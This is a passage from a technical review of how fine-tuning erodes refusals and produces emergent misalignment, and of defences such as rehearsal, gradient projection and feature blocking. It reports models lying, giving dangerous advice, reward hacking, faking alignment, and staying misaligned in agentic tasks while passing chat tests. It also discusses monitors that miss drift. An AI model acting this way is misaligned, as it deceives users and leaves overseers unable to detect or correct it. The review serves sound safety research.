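Much of the evidence on sudden change comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code containing a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

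Two control datasets didn't make models broadly misaligned in the original tests. One contained secure code. In the other, described earlier, the user gave a legitimate purpose for the insecure code. So neither training on code nor the insecure answers alone could explain the effect.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. The researchers also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Emergent misalignment can therefore occur in a model that was never trained on refusal data to balance its helpfulness data. The experiments can still show how behaviour changes as the training data change.

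Low rates of misalignment should also be compared with the rates after harmless training. In *Position* (2026), 4.5% of coherent replies were misaligned after fine-tuning on a dataset of scatological preferences. An earlier study had reported 4.0% after training on insecure code.

### Mixing good and bad data

Wang and colleagues looked for internal changes with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. They found ten features, out of 2.1 million, that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They propose that the model learned such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens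 these characters because they make bad answers more likely.

They then trained GPT-4o on datasets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) did something similar with medical advice and two open models, and tested whether the models sought resources for themselves, accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chat.

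| Study and model | Bad data | Answers in the standard test | What changed earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Health advice | Misaligned from 25% bad data | Persona feature, at 5% |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Insecure code | Mildly misaligned at 75% | Persona feature, at 5% |
| Kaplan, Qwen3.5-9B | Medical advice | No change up to 75%, a change at 90% | Internal readings, and answers without reasoning |
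| Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o | Insecure code | Under 0.4% misaligned at every mix up to 90% | Answers with a coding-style system prompt, 22.3% misaligned at 20% |

The persona feature did change before the answers in Wang and colleagues' test. But each point in their comparison is a separate model trained on a different mix, so the comparison shows that the feature can flag a bad dataset, not that it can predict a failure later in the same training run. They had also selected the feature using models they already knew were misaligned. Ranking features by how much they changed on the training data, without a misalignment test, still put it among the top 100, but a developer watching for an unknown kind of failure would have to judge which of the many changes mattered.

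Part of the gap probably comes from comparing a continuous measurement with a pass-or-fail score. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured both kinds of change in three misaligned models. When the models wrote freely, between 27% and 35% of their answers were misaligned. But in 149 of 150 comparisons on the main set of fixed answer pairs, fine-tuning had made the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one. The researchers had picked those pairs from one of the models' own outputs, which makes such a result more likely. In each model, nine of ten validation pairs shifted the same way.

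Kaplan's threshold depended on whether the model reasoned before answering, as Qwen3.5-9B normally does. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same fine-tuned models gave steadily worse answers as the share of harmful advice grew. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text still seemed to hide about half as much of the shift as real reasoning did. Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason before answering, showed no such threshold, and its answers worsened in step with its internal readings.

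### Fast realignment

Wang and colleagues also took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. (That makes 140 examples, though the paper gives 120.) After the same number of steps on correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned. On a wider range of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

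A threshold helps explain such speed. If the bad answers are only slightly more likely than the good ones, a small change in the scores can reverse their order. Recovery can also look faster than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign a model and then protect it from a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again.

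### Failures outside the test

Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can pass a standard test because the questions don't resemble the bad training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they asked about boredom on a fishing trip. Similarly, GPT-4o trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. With a coding-style system prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, which is still small but about ten times the standard rate.

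In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the amount of benign data made little difference to such hidden behaviour. Models trained on medical data gave misaligned answers 18.5–22.8% of the time when the prompt contained a trigger and at most 0.5% when it didn't.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related failure in November 2025, in training closer to what developers do. According to Kaplan's summary, a model learned to cheat on coding tasks to get a higher reward and then became misaligned in six evaluations, including tests of sabotage and of pretending to be aligned. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model looked aligned in chat tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where it takes actions instead of only answering questions.

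This can happen without a threshold or opposing data. Once the model answers the chat prompts well, those examples barely change its weights. If its agentic behaviour depends on different features, the chat training will do little to correct it. Wang and colleagues' smaller experiment on reward hacking also suggests this. Their model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it was more deceptive than before, and the toxic persona feature was more active.

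### Phase transitions during training

A phase transition is a rapid change from one state to another, such as water freezing. Turner and colleagues reported one in 2025 in models trained with rank-1 LoRA, which changes a weight matrix along a single direction. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the models learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, and their behaviour also changed.

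*An Emergent Mirage* tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 14B on bad financial advice. At each point in training, the researchers computed the cosine between two directions, one from the current LoRA weights to those five steps earlier and the other to those five steps later. A cosine of −1 means training is going straight ahead, and 1 means it has reversed. They found a sharp turn near step 200, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misalignment or recur when they repeated the cycle of bad and good advice.

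Other results suggest a gradual change. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found that misalignment rose as training loss fell, and that the rise was roughly logarithmic in most cases. The models' activations before fine-tuning also predicted 20–50% of the variation in how misaligned their answers to different questions were afterwards.

According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that behaviour changes well after the gradient's length peaks, and they propose the peak as an early warning. But a peak may appear whenever a model learns something quickly, including something harmless, so it would be a useful alarm only if it looked different in harmful and harmless runs.

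*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) measured how the shape of the point cloud formed by a model's activations changes. In three pretrained models, this shape changed considerably during fine-tuning, while refusal rates stayed near 2–3%. The shape changed fastest at the same time as the models' token probabilities or, in several cases, slightly earlier, so any warning would have been short.

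The internal state can also jump, at least in theory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models in which many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. The theory compares two solutions, $u$ and $v$, by how probable each becomes after $n$ examples. Leaving out smaller terms, the log-odds in favour of $u$ are

$$-n(\ell_u-\ell_v) + (\lambda_v-\lambda_u)\log n$$

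where $\ell$ is the loss per example and $\lambda$ measures complexity. Suppose $u$ is simpler but has a loss 0.01 higher, and $\lambda$ is 5 lower. At 3,500 examples, $u$ is favoured by about 330 to 1. At 5,000, $v$ is favoured by about 1,650 to 1. Increasing the data by less than half has reversed the preference completely. The result concerns Bayesian inference, however, and gradient descent doesn't have to switch at the same point.

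### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, changed weights directly instead of training them. They took four chat models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, chose a random direction $\hat d$ and measured the attack success rate at

$$\theta + \alpha\hat d$$

Peng, Chen and colleagues scaled each random direction $\hat d$ so that $\alpha = 0.1$ moves each layer's weights by a tenth of their length. Small movements left refusals intact, but beyond a certain distance the models abruptly stopped refusing. They call the safe region a safety basin.

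The measurement probably makes the edge look steeper. They used 80 similar harmful requests, generated the responses deterministically and counted refusals by keyword. These are nearly the conditions in the table's "similar prompts, likeliest token" column.

When Peng, Chen and colleagues tested mathematics, history and policy questions, scores fell gradually rather than suddenly, even though each answer is still right or wrong. Sudden drops may be specific to safety, although Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, describe basins for mathematics and coding too. Alternatively, the exam questions may vary more in difficulty than the harmful requests, which would spread out the failures as in the "varied prompts" column. Plotting each request's refusal margin against $\alpha$ would help separate these explanations.

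A basin that is wide in random directions gives limited protection against fine-tuning, because fine-tuning doesn't move the weights at random. Training Llama 2 on ten harmful examples raised its attack success rate from near zero to 85.2%. Yang and colleagues also found in *AsFT* that the safe region is narrow in some directions.

### Whether the drift gives warning

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3 8B during fine-tuning on 5,000 Dolly examples. Early on, the weights moved from 0 to 6.0 along a direction associated with danger, while the model's safety score fell from 5.0 to 4.0. The weights had moved a long way before safety collapsed, but a developer could already have seen the decline in the model's replies.

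The size of the internal change alone is a poor warning sign. In a stress test for *Safety Anchor* (2026), researchers restored a model's harmful abilities while its activations moved less than they did in harmless training. A monitor that measures only distance would have rated the harmful run as safer. Direction matters more, but even a monitor based on directions may give little advance warning. Kaplan reports that the monitor used in the medical-advice experiment detects significant drift at about the point in training when the replies become measurably misaligned.

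An amateur researcher's toy experiment from June 2026 shows both a successful warning and a missed one. The researcher trained a small transformer on an ordinary skill and a simple refusal rule, then fine-tuned it on an unrelated task in three runs with different random seeds. A monitor checked the activations along a refusal direction and the gradients of both behaviours, using alert rules fixed before the final runs.

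The refusal margin started near 10 and declined smoothly, halving about every 40 to 150 steps. Refusals failed at steps 210, 300 and 2,000. The alert came at step 60 in every run, 150 to 1,940 steps before refusals failed. But accuracy on the ordinary skill had dropped below 90% between steps 10 and 20, so the alert came at least 40 steps too late for that skill.

A smooth margin can still make the time of failure very uncertain. Suppose it follows

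$$m(t) = 10\cdot 2^{-t/100} - \delta$$

The margin reaches zero after about 330 steps if $\delta = 1$ and about 1,000 steps if $\delta = 0.01$. The margin began at 10, yet a difference of about one unit in $\delta$ triples the time to failure because the margin is hardly moving as it nears zero.

The alert didn't predict when refusals would fail, since it came at step 60 whether they had 150 steps left or nearly 2,000. In a control with a different vocabulary, the alert also came in two runs where refusals survived, although the refusal margins had fallen by about 36%. The refusal rule's gradient was about 300 times smaller than the ordinary skill's, which suggests that the rule was close to saturation and could fail without a hidden balance between opposing gradients. The experiment used three seeds and a hand-built rule, so it can't show how much warning the alert would give in a real chat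 model.

### Instruments for finding a hidden balance

Influence functions, which apply the earlier sensitivity formula to single training examples, could look for the balance itself.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested such estimates by retraining. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers were misaligned afterwards. To get the gradient of misalignment, they had a judge score ten answers to each of 44 questions and contrasted the better answers with the worse ones. They ranked the training examples by influence, removed some and trained again, with 12 runs for each selection.

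Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed the result. Removing the most influential fifth lowered misalignment to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Every example contained bad advice, so even a uniformly harmful dataset can include examples that weaken the effect of the others. Training on those examples alone still misaligned the model, however.

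Comparing gradients by cosine similarity, without the Hessian, worked almost as well. The rankings worked best in the model that produced them, so a developer couldn't simply reuse another model's scores.

To trace misalignment back to pretraining text, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the likely sources of features that control it. They repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This supports the idea that fine-tuning strengthens characters the model had already learned, but it doesn't show that gradients from those documents opposed those from the safety data when safety training ended.

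To find a hidden balance, researchers would have to apply influence functions to the original training mix, with the refusal margin as the behaviour. Take the balanced one-parameter model, with 90% "refuse" labels and 10% "comply" labels. The "refuse" labels have a total influence of 1 on the margin, and the "comply" labels have −1. In the saturated model, the "refuse" labels also have an influence of about 1, because the gradient and the curvature shrink together, but there is no opposing −1. The sign of a balance is therefore a large negative influence from some other part of the mix, not a large influence from the refusal data. (Damping, which many practical estimates add to the Hessian, would shrink the saturated model's influence much more than the balanced model's.)

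Susceptibilities measure the same kind of response without inverting the Hessian. The name comes from physics, where a susceptibility is how strongly a material responds to a small outside field. Here the response is the change in the average refusal margin over many settings of the weights near the trained model, and the small change is extra weight on data source $j$. If each setting has a probability proportional to $e^{-nL(\theta)}$ times a fixed prior, differentiating the average gives

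$$\frac{d\langle m\rangle}{d\varepsilon} = -n\,\mathrm{Cov}(m, L_j)$$

where $L_j$ is the loss on that source. Researchers would sample nearby weights, record the margin and the loss for each sample, and calculate how the two vary together. If nearby settings that fit the helpfulness data better also have lower refusal margins, then giving that data more weight should weaken refusals. Near the bottom of a single smooth valley, with large $n$, the result matches the influence formula, but the method doesn't require the loss to have that shape.

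Researchers could also use either instrument to test for a tipping point. In the two-valley model, sensitivity rose tenfold while the margin fell by little more than a third. To look for this pattern in a chat model, they could save copies during fine-tuning and estimate each copy's sensitivity to a small, fixed change in the data. A steep rise in sensitivity while the margin was still well above zero would be evidence of instability. If the margin were simply drifting down to zero, there would usually be no such rise.

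## Do methods that restore the balance keep safety in place?

If refusals depend on opposing data, putting refusal examples back into fine-tuning should protect them. Other defences use no refusal examples and only limit how the model changes. Testing each defence can also help identify the cause, because the four explanations make different predictions about which defences should work.

| Explanation | What should keep refusals in place |
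|---|---|
| A balance between competing data | Enough refusal data to match the push from the other data |
| A thin layer near the output | Protecting the few components that refusals depend on |
| Ordinary forgetting | Small reminders of the old data, or limits on movement in sensitive directions |
| Careless fine-tuning | Smaller updates, even without refusal data |

### Mixing old examples into new training

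In rehearsal, developers keep a small store of old examples and fill part of each new training batch from it. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, kept 1,000 images while training a network on three rotated copies of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. When they rotated each copy by a further 80 degrees instead of 10, final average accuracy fell by only 6.6 points. Rehearsal did much worse on a series of 20 photograph-labelling tasks, where final average accuracy was 32.9%.

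Safety examples making up around 1% of the data can be enough to preserve safety behaviour. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) added randomly chosen safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca examples and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA. One automated judge scored harm from 0 to 4, and another measured attack success on a separate set of prompts.

| Safety examples added | Share of the data | Harm score | Attack success |
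|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25% | 2.16 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.84 | 38.7% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.95 | 14.4% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.64 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.57 | 7.1% |

Without safety examples the harm score was 2.37. The choice of examples also mattered. With 150 examples, refusals spread evenly over the categories of harm brought the score to 1.19, against 1.48 for a random selection. The best set of 100 cut the score by 41%. (The abstract gives the share as 0.05%, but 100 in 20,000 is 0.5%.)

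### Why a few examples are enough

These small shares are hard to reconcile with the elasticity theory. If pretraining data worked against refusals in proportion to its size, 250 safety examples could have almost no effect. But the pretraining data is absent during fine-tuning, so the safety examples only have to counter the effect of the new data.

That pull may be very small. In the one-parameter model, when the probability of refusing is 0.9, a "refuse" label pulls the logit up with a strength of 0.1. If such labels make up 1% of the data, their pull averaged over the whole dataset is 0.001. This balances the other examples if they pull the logit down by about 0.001 each on average, which is about 1/900 of the pull from a "comply" label. Most Alpaca examples have nothing to do with harmful requests, so a pull that weak is plausible.

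Few examples might also be enough because refusing is easy to learn. Pham and colleagues' starting model seems to have been the pretrained Llama 2, in which case their safety examples taught refusals instead of preserving them. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* provides a useful control. Its authors trained the pretrained Llama 2 7B to follow instructions, with or without about 7,700 safety examples. They then fine-tuned both versions on harmless data and measured the share of harmful replies:

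| Earlier safety training | Fine-tuning data | No safety examples added | 3% safety examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Alpaca | 55.3% | 31.7% |
| Yes | Alpaca | 32.3% | 21.7% |
| No | SAMSum (dialogue summaries) | 55.7% | 17.7% |
| Yes | SAMSum (dialogue summaries) | 29.7% | 2.7% |

The added examples improved safety by more percentage points in the model without earlier safety training than in the model with it. Much of the safety that seems preserved is therefore newly learned. The earlier training still had some effect, since the model that had it ended 10 to 15 points safer.

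### Rehearsal can overshoot

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another. They added the same 500 rehearsal examples to each task's 5,000: 350 harmful requests with refusals, and 150 alarming but harmless requests with helpful answers. Mistral's attack success rate ended an average of 51.1 points below the original model's, but its refusal rate on harmless requests that looked harmful rose by 53.4 points.

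A method that only preserved refusals would have left both rates near their starting values. The balance view predicts that a larger share of refusals will make the model refuse more, but so does any view on which the model learns from its data. The 150 helpful answers evidently didn't teach Mistral to tell the two kinds of request apart.

In Llama, most refusals after rehearsal persisted when the researchers erased the refusal direction they had extracted from the same model, so rehearsal may have taught the model additional ways to refuse.

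More safety data doesn't always help. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety examples during fine-tuning on GSM8K. With one safety dataset, a few examples greatly reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again. *DataRx* suggests that the model overfitted to the limited range of risks in those examples. If safety were a simple balance between refusing and complying, adding safety examples would not raise attack success.

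### The stability gap

Rehearsal can also fail temporarily. De Lange and colleagues tested their networks after every training step instead of only at the end of each task. Accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply when a new task began, then partly recovered, a pattern they call the stability gap. In the photograph series, the lowest accuracy on each earlier task averaged 0.5%. The gap was larger when the tasks differed more. With the rotated digits, the average low point was 94.3% for 10-degree rotations and 69.2% for 80-degree ones. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports the gap even when the network trains on all the old data alongside the new.

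De Lange and colleagues attribute the gap to saturation. When the new task begins, the network already fits the old examples, so their gradient is close to zero and the new task alone determines the first steps. As those steps damage the old skill, the old examples' gradient grows and the network relearns what it lost.

An example with two weights shows why full rehearsal doesn't prevent this. Let the refusal loss be $a^2$ and the new task's loss $(a+b-1)^2$, and start training on their sum at $a=b=0$. Both losses are zero at $a=0$, $b=1$, so they can be minimised together, and training converges to that point. But at the start the refusal loss has zero gradient, and the new task's gradient moves both weights equally. Under continuous-time gradient descent, $a$ rises to 0.27 before the refusal loss brings it back towards zero.

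In a balanced model, by contrast, the refusal data already have a sizeable gradient, so they should oppose the fine-tuning gradient from the first step. In the balanced one-parameter model, the logit doesn't move if developers replace the old "comply" labels with new ones and keep 90% of the labels as "refuse".

Researchers could try to tell the two states apart by fine-tuning a chat model on its original refusal data plus new harmless data and recording the refusal margin after every step. A dip followed by a recovery would suggest saturation. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured attack success only at the end of each task, so they would have missed a brief dip.

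### Matching the original model

Developers can penalise the model for changing its outputs on the stored prompts, rather than train it on fixed refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this form of rehearsal, called distillation, with the same 500 examples. Mistral's attack success rate ended an average of 5.4 points below the original model's, and needless refusals rose by 5.1 points. Distillation therefore kept the model close to its original behaviour, much closer than training on refusals did.

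The distillation penalty has no gradient when fine-tuning begins, so it doesn't oppose the new data at first, but it pulls the model back once the outputs drift. Suppose new data pull a refusal logit down from 6.9 with a constant strength of 0.01. A penalty of half the squared change in the logit stops the fall once the logit has dropped by 0.01. "Refuse" labels with the same weight stop it only at a logit of 4.6, where their upward pull has grown to 0.01.

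In both cases the model starts out saturated and ends with two equal and opposite pulls, so rehearsal can create a gradient balance where there was none. If the next round of fine-tuning exerts the same pull without the rehearsal data, nothing will oppose that pull.

Companies rarely release their safety data, so *GR-SAP* (2026) has the model answer a set of prompts and mixes those answers into the fine-tuning data. On average, a model's own sampled answers also have a zero gradient at the start, for the reason given earlier, so they work like distillation.

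The penalty seems to work only if it is applied on safety-related prompts, because a model can keep its usual outputs on ordinary tasks while its refusals change. Bach and colleagues penalised KL divergence from the original model without using any safety data. Averaged over a series of four tasks, attack success in Qwen 2.5 was 33.5% with the penalty and 36.7% with no defence. In Llama 3.1, it was 43.6% with the penalty and 44.2% without.

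### Projecting away the conflict

If the damage comes from gradient conflict, removing the conflicting part of each update should prevent it. Gradient episodic memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced in 2017, does this with stored examples of old tasks. At each step it takes the dot product of the new gradient with each old task's gradient. If any dot product is negative, it replaces the new gradient with the closest one that conflicts with none of the old tasks' gradients.

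For a task gradient $g_t$ and a single refusal gradient $g_s$ that conflict, the replacement is

$$g_t' = g_t - \frac{g_t^\top g_s}{|g_s|^2}\,g_s$$

Take $g_s = (2, 1)$ and $g_t = (-2, 1)$. Their product is −3 and $|g_s|^2$ is 5, so

$$g_t' = (-2, 1) + 0.6\,(2, 1) = (-0.8, 1.6)$$

The new gradient is at right angles to $g_s$, so to first order a step no longer changes the refusal loss.

PCGrad, a 2020 method for training one network on several tasks at once, projects both gradients and adds the results. SafeGrad, the defence that Yi and colleagues propose, projects only the task gradient and then adds the full refusal gradient. The table shows how much each method lowers the two losses in this example, in units of the learning rate:

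| Method | Combined gradient | Fall in refusal loss | Fall in task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task gradient alone | (−2, 1) | −3 (a rise) | 5 |
| Plain sum | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| GEM | (−0.8, 1.6) | 0 | 3.2 |
| PCGrad | (0, 3.2) | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| SafeGrad | (1.2, 2.6) | 5 | 0.2 |

All of these methods produce weighted sums of the two gradients. SafeGrad's gradient is $g_t + 1.6\,g_s$, and PCGrad's gradient has the same direction as the plain sum but is 1.6 times as long. With two data sources, projection amounts to choosing new weights at every step.

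Projection also doesn't remove the stability gap. De Lange and colleagues found a larger gap with GEM than with ordinary rehearsal, although GEM's test depends only on the angle between gradients and so might be expected to protect old skills even when their gradients are small. They left the reason partly open. The gap may be larger because GEM never trains on the old examples, so it can't directly repair damage that curvature causes.

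### How well SafeGrad works

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 examples, some of them harmful and the rest film reviews to label. They compared SafeGrad with simply mixing in 100 safety examples. The figures are the share of unsafe replies to harmful prompts:

| Harmful share of the data | No defence | 100 safety examples mixed in | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
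| 10% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 3.9% |
| 25% | 53.8% | 37.5% | 4.2% |
| Average of five shares | 49.4% | 22.8% | 4.0% |

Accuracy on the film reviews stayed near 94% throughout. The defence also worked on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

The simple mixing column is the best evidence in this section for a real balance. The number of safety examples stayed at 100 while the number of harmful examples rose from 50 in the first row to 100 in the second and 250 in the third, and the protection weakened at each step. The two kinds of example teach opposite answers to similar requests, so their ratio matters, as the balance view predicts. Benign fine-tuning data contradicts the refusals less directly, which helps explain why a much smaller share of safety data can be enough.

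It is less clear that projection explains SafeGrad's success. With 20% harmful data, simple mixing left 32.7% of replies unsafe, and projection with an ordinary refusal loss left 11.7%. But safety examples made up only 9% of the mixed data, whereas SafeGrad draws a separate batch of them at every step and gives their gradient full weight, so they counted about ten times as much as in simple mixing. A weighted sum without projection that gives the safety examples the same weight would be a fairer comparison.

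Replacing the ordinary refusal loss with KL divergence from the original model lowered the figure further, to 4.4%. With ten safety examples and 10% harmful data, the ordinary loss left 31.5% of replies unsafe, compared with 4.6% for the KL loss. Both used projection. So projection alone gave little protection when safety data were scarce. Yi and colleagues didn't report the KL loss without projection.

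The projection also changes the task gradient very little. At a cosine of −0.16, the most negative value measured across the data mixes, it shortens the gradient by about 1%. When all the data was harmless, the cosine was slightly positive, so on average the projection would have had nothing to remove at the start. SafeGrad is therefore mainly evidence about harmful fine-tuning.

### Simple weighted sums

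Research on multi-task learning gives more reason to doubt that projection is essential. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding the task losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat more complex methods in supervised and reinforcement learning. They suggest that many of those methods work partly as regularisation. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reached a similar conclusion for weighted sums of the losses on language and vision tasks, and noted that earlier comparisons had used poorly tuned baselines.

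Later work mostly agrees. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023), tuned weights beat every other method on six image domains, although gradient-based methods did well on a set of face-labelling tasks. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large studies in which weighted sums did as well or better, and says the main remaining problem is the search needed to find good weights. These results may not extend to every kind of safety training, because *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) says how these methods behave in reinforcement fine-tuning of language models is "largely untested".

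*PiKE* (2025) reports that gradient conflicts rarely occur in large-scale language model training, where the gradients of different tasks are usually aligned or nearly at right angles. This does not necessarily rule out a hidden balance, because the paper formally defines conflict as a negative dot product between one task's gradient and the total gradient. In a perfectly balanced model the total gradient is zero, so every dot product is zero and no conflict would be detected.

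### Filtering the fine-tuning data

Developers can also remove the training examples that most damage safety. In the same series of four tasks, Bach and colleagues compared their filter, which keeps examples with medium gradients, with one that keeps those with the smallest gradients. In Qwen 2.5, the medium-gradient filter reduced attack success to 10.2%. The smallest-gradient filter reduced it to 8.4% but lowered task performance by 0.8 points. In Llama 3.1, attack success was 18.3% with the medium-gradient filter and 13.3% with the smallest-gradient filter.

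Elastic weight consolidation, the method from the forgetting literature, reduced attack success to 17.4% in Qwen 2.5, but only to 40.2% in Llama 3.1. The paper's text says that it made Llama less safe. This was true on HarmBench, where the rate was 31.0% with the method and 27.8% without it, but on the main test the method helped slightly. The paper describes the method as protecting weights that matter for tasks. Calculating the weights' importance from refusals would test the forgetting view more directly.

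In an earlier experiment on Dolly alone, models trained on large-gradient examples produced outputs closer to the pretrained model's than those trained on medium-gradient examples did (KL divergence of 0.14 against 0.18 in Qwen 2.5, and 0.51 against 0.68 in Llama 3.1). Bach and colleagues see this as support for elasticity. It is evidence of reversion, since a random change wouldn't be expected to bring a model closer to its pretrained version. But the large-gradient examples have very short, direct answers, and learning to give them could make a chat model resemble its pretrained version without any stored pull towards it. The filter's success fits every explanation, because smaller and less disruptive updates should help whatever the cause.

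GradShield, described earlier, targets refusals more directly by scoring each example on whether it would lower the refusal margin. Hu and colleagues report that removing the worst examples kept attack success below 6% on mixtures of harmless and harmful data. Like the SafeGrad results, this shows that conflict matters when the data contain harmful examples. Guo and colleagues' experiment on Alpaca is more relevant to benign fine-tuning. In that experiment, over half of the attacks succeeded even after training on the least conflicting examples.

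### Choosing different safety data

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* changed the original safety training instead. For each fine-tuning task, it used the 5,000 safety examples whose internal representations were most similar to the task data, the 5,000 least similar, or a random 5,000. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies 44.7% of the time if it had been safety-trained on the most similar examples and 39.7% if it had been trained on the least similar. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, the figures were 39.0% and 35.7%. The largest difference in the main comparisons was 10.3 points, in Llama 2 13B after SAMSum.

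Both the balance view and the forgetting view can explain this result, because data that produce different activations barely affect what safety training changed, whether or not the two gradients oppose each other.

The effect also has exceptions. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, the 7B model with the least similar safety data was slightly more harmful than the one with the most similar, at 69.7% against 67.0%. The amount of safety data may matter more than its similarity. Using all of the roughly 7,700 safety examples lowered the rate after training on Alpaca to 32.3%, well below the rate with either selection of 5,000.

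### Learning from the model's own answers

On-policy reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it has just written and makes those that earn a high reward more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that this method preserves earlier knowledge and abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning does, at similar performance on the new task. They attribute this to how little the model's outputs change, measured by KL divergence on the new task.

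Suppose a model gets a question wrong half the time, and otherwise gives the right answer in one of two wordings, with probabilities of 40% and 10%. Reinforcement learning can solve the task just by removing the wrong answer, which leaves the wordings at 80% and 20%. Supervised training on data that always use the rarer wording pushes that wording to 100%. Both models are always right, but the KL divergence from the original model is 0.69 after reinforcement learning and 2.3 after supervised training.

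It is uncertain how well this divergence predicts forgetting. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the *RL's Razor* experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but divergence explained only about 27% of the variation (a correlation of 0.52). In the same paper, supervised training on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning also reduced forgetting, so the source of the answers seems to matter as well as the training algorithm. This agrees with Fraser and colleagues' finding that Llama kept more of its safety when trained on its own answers.

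These results show that a model can keep old abilities without rehearsing them. But we can't use them to choose between the explanations of why refusals are fragile, because under every explanation, changing the model less should protect refusals.

### Blocking a few features

The thin-layer view predicts that protecting a small part of the network should be enough. *BLOCK-EM* tests a version of this for emergent misalignment. Its authors compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after training on bad financial advice, and picked 20 features of a middle layer that could both cause misalignment and repair it. They then trained the original model again with a penalty on those features:

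$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_k \max\!\left(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{orig}}\right)^2$$

Here $z_k$ is the current strength of feature $k$, and $z_k^{\text{orig}}$ is its strength in the original model. The sign is reversed for features that weaken in the misaligned model. The penalty is zero until a feature moves in the harmful direction.

After one epoch, a moderate penalty cut misaligned answers from 40% to 21%. The strongest penalty cut them to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after the blocked one avoided most of this incoherence. The same 20 features also worked for bad advice on health, law and other subjects. Penalising random features did not have the same effect.

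With more epochs, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. It also returned when the researchers froze the later layers, so it did not depend on those layers learning to get round the block. Restoring the original model's activations at the blocked layer removed the misalignment, so the cause lay at or before that layer. When the researchers repeated their search, they found new features there that could also produce misalignment. Adding these to the penalty kept misalignment lower during long training.

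A few features were therefore enough to control the behaviour at first, but training could produce it through others. Wei, Huang and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning still removed refusals after they froze the weights that mattered most for refusing. This is evidence that the thin-layer view doesn't fully explain the damage. The bad advice kept pushing the model in the same direction throughout training, so the return of misalignment doesn't require a hidden balance.
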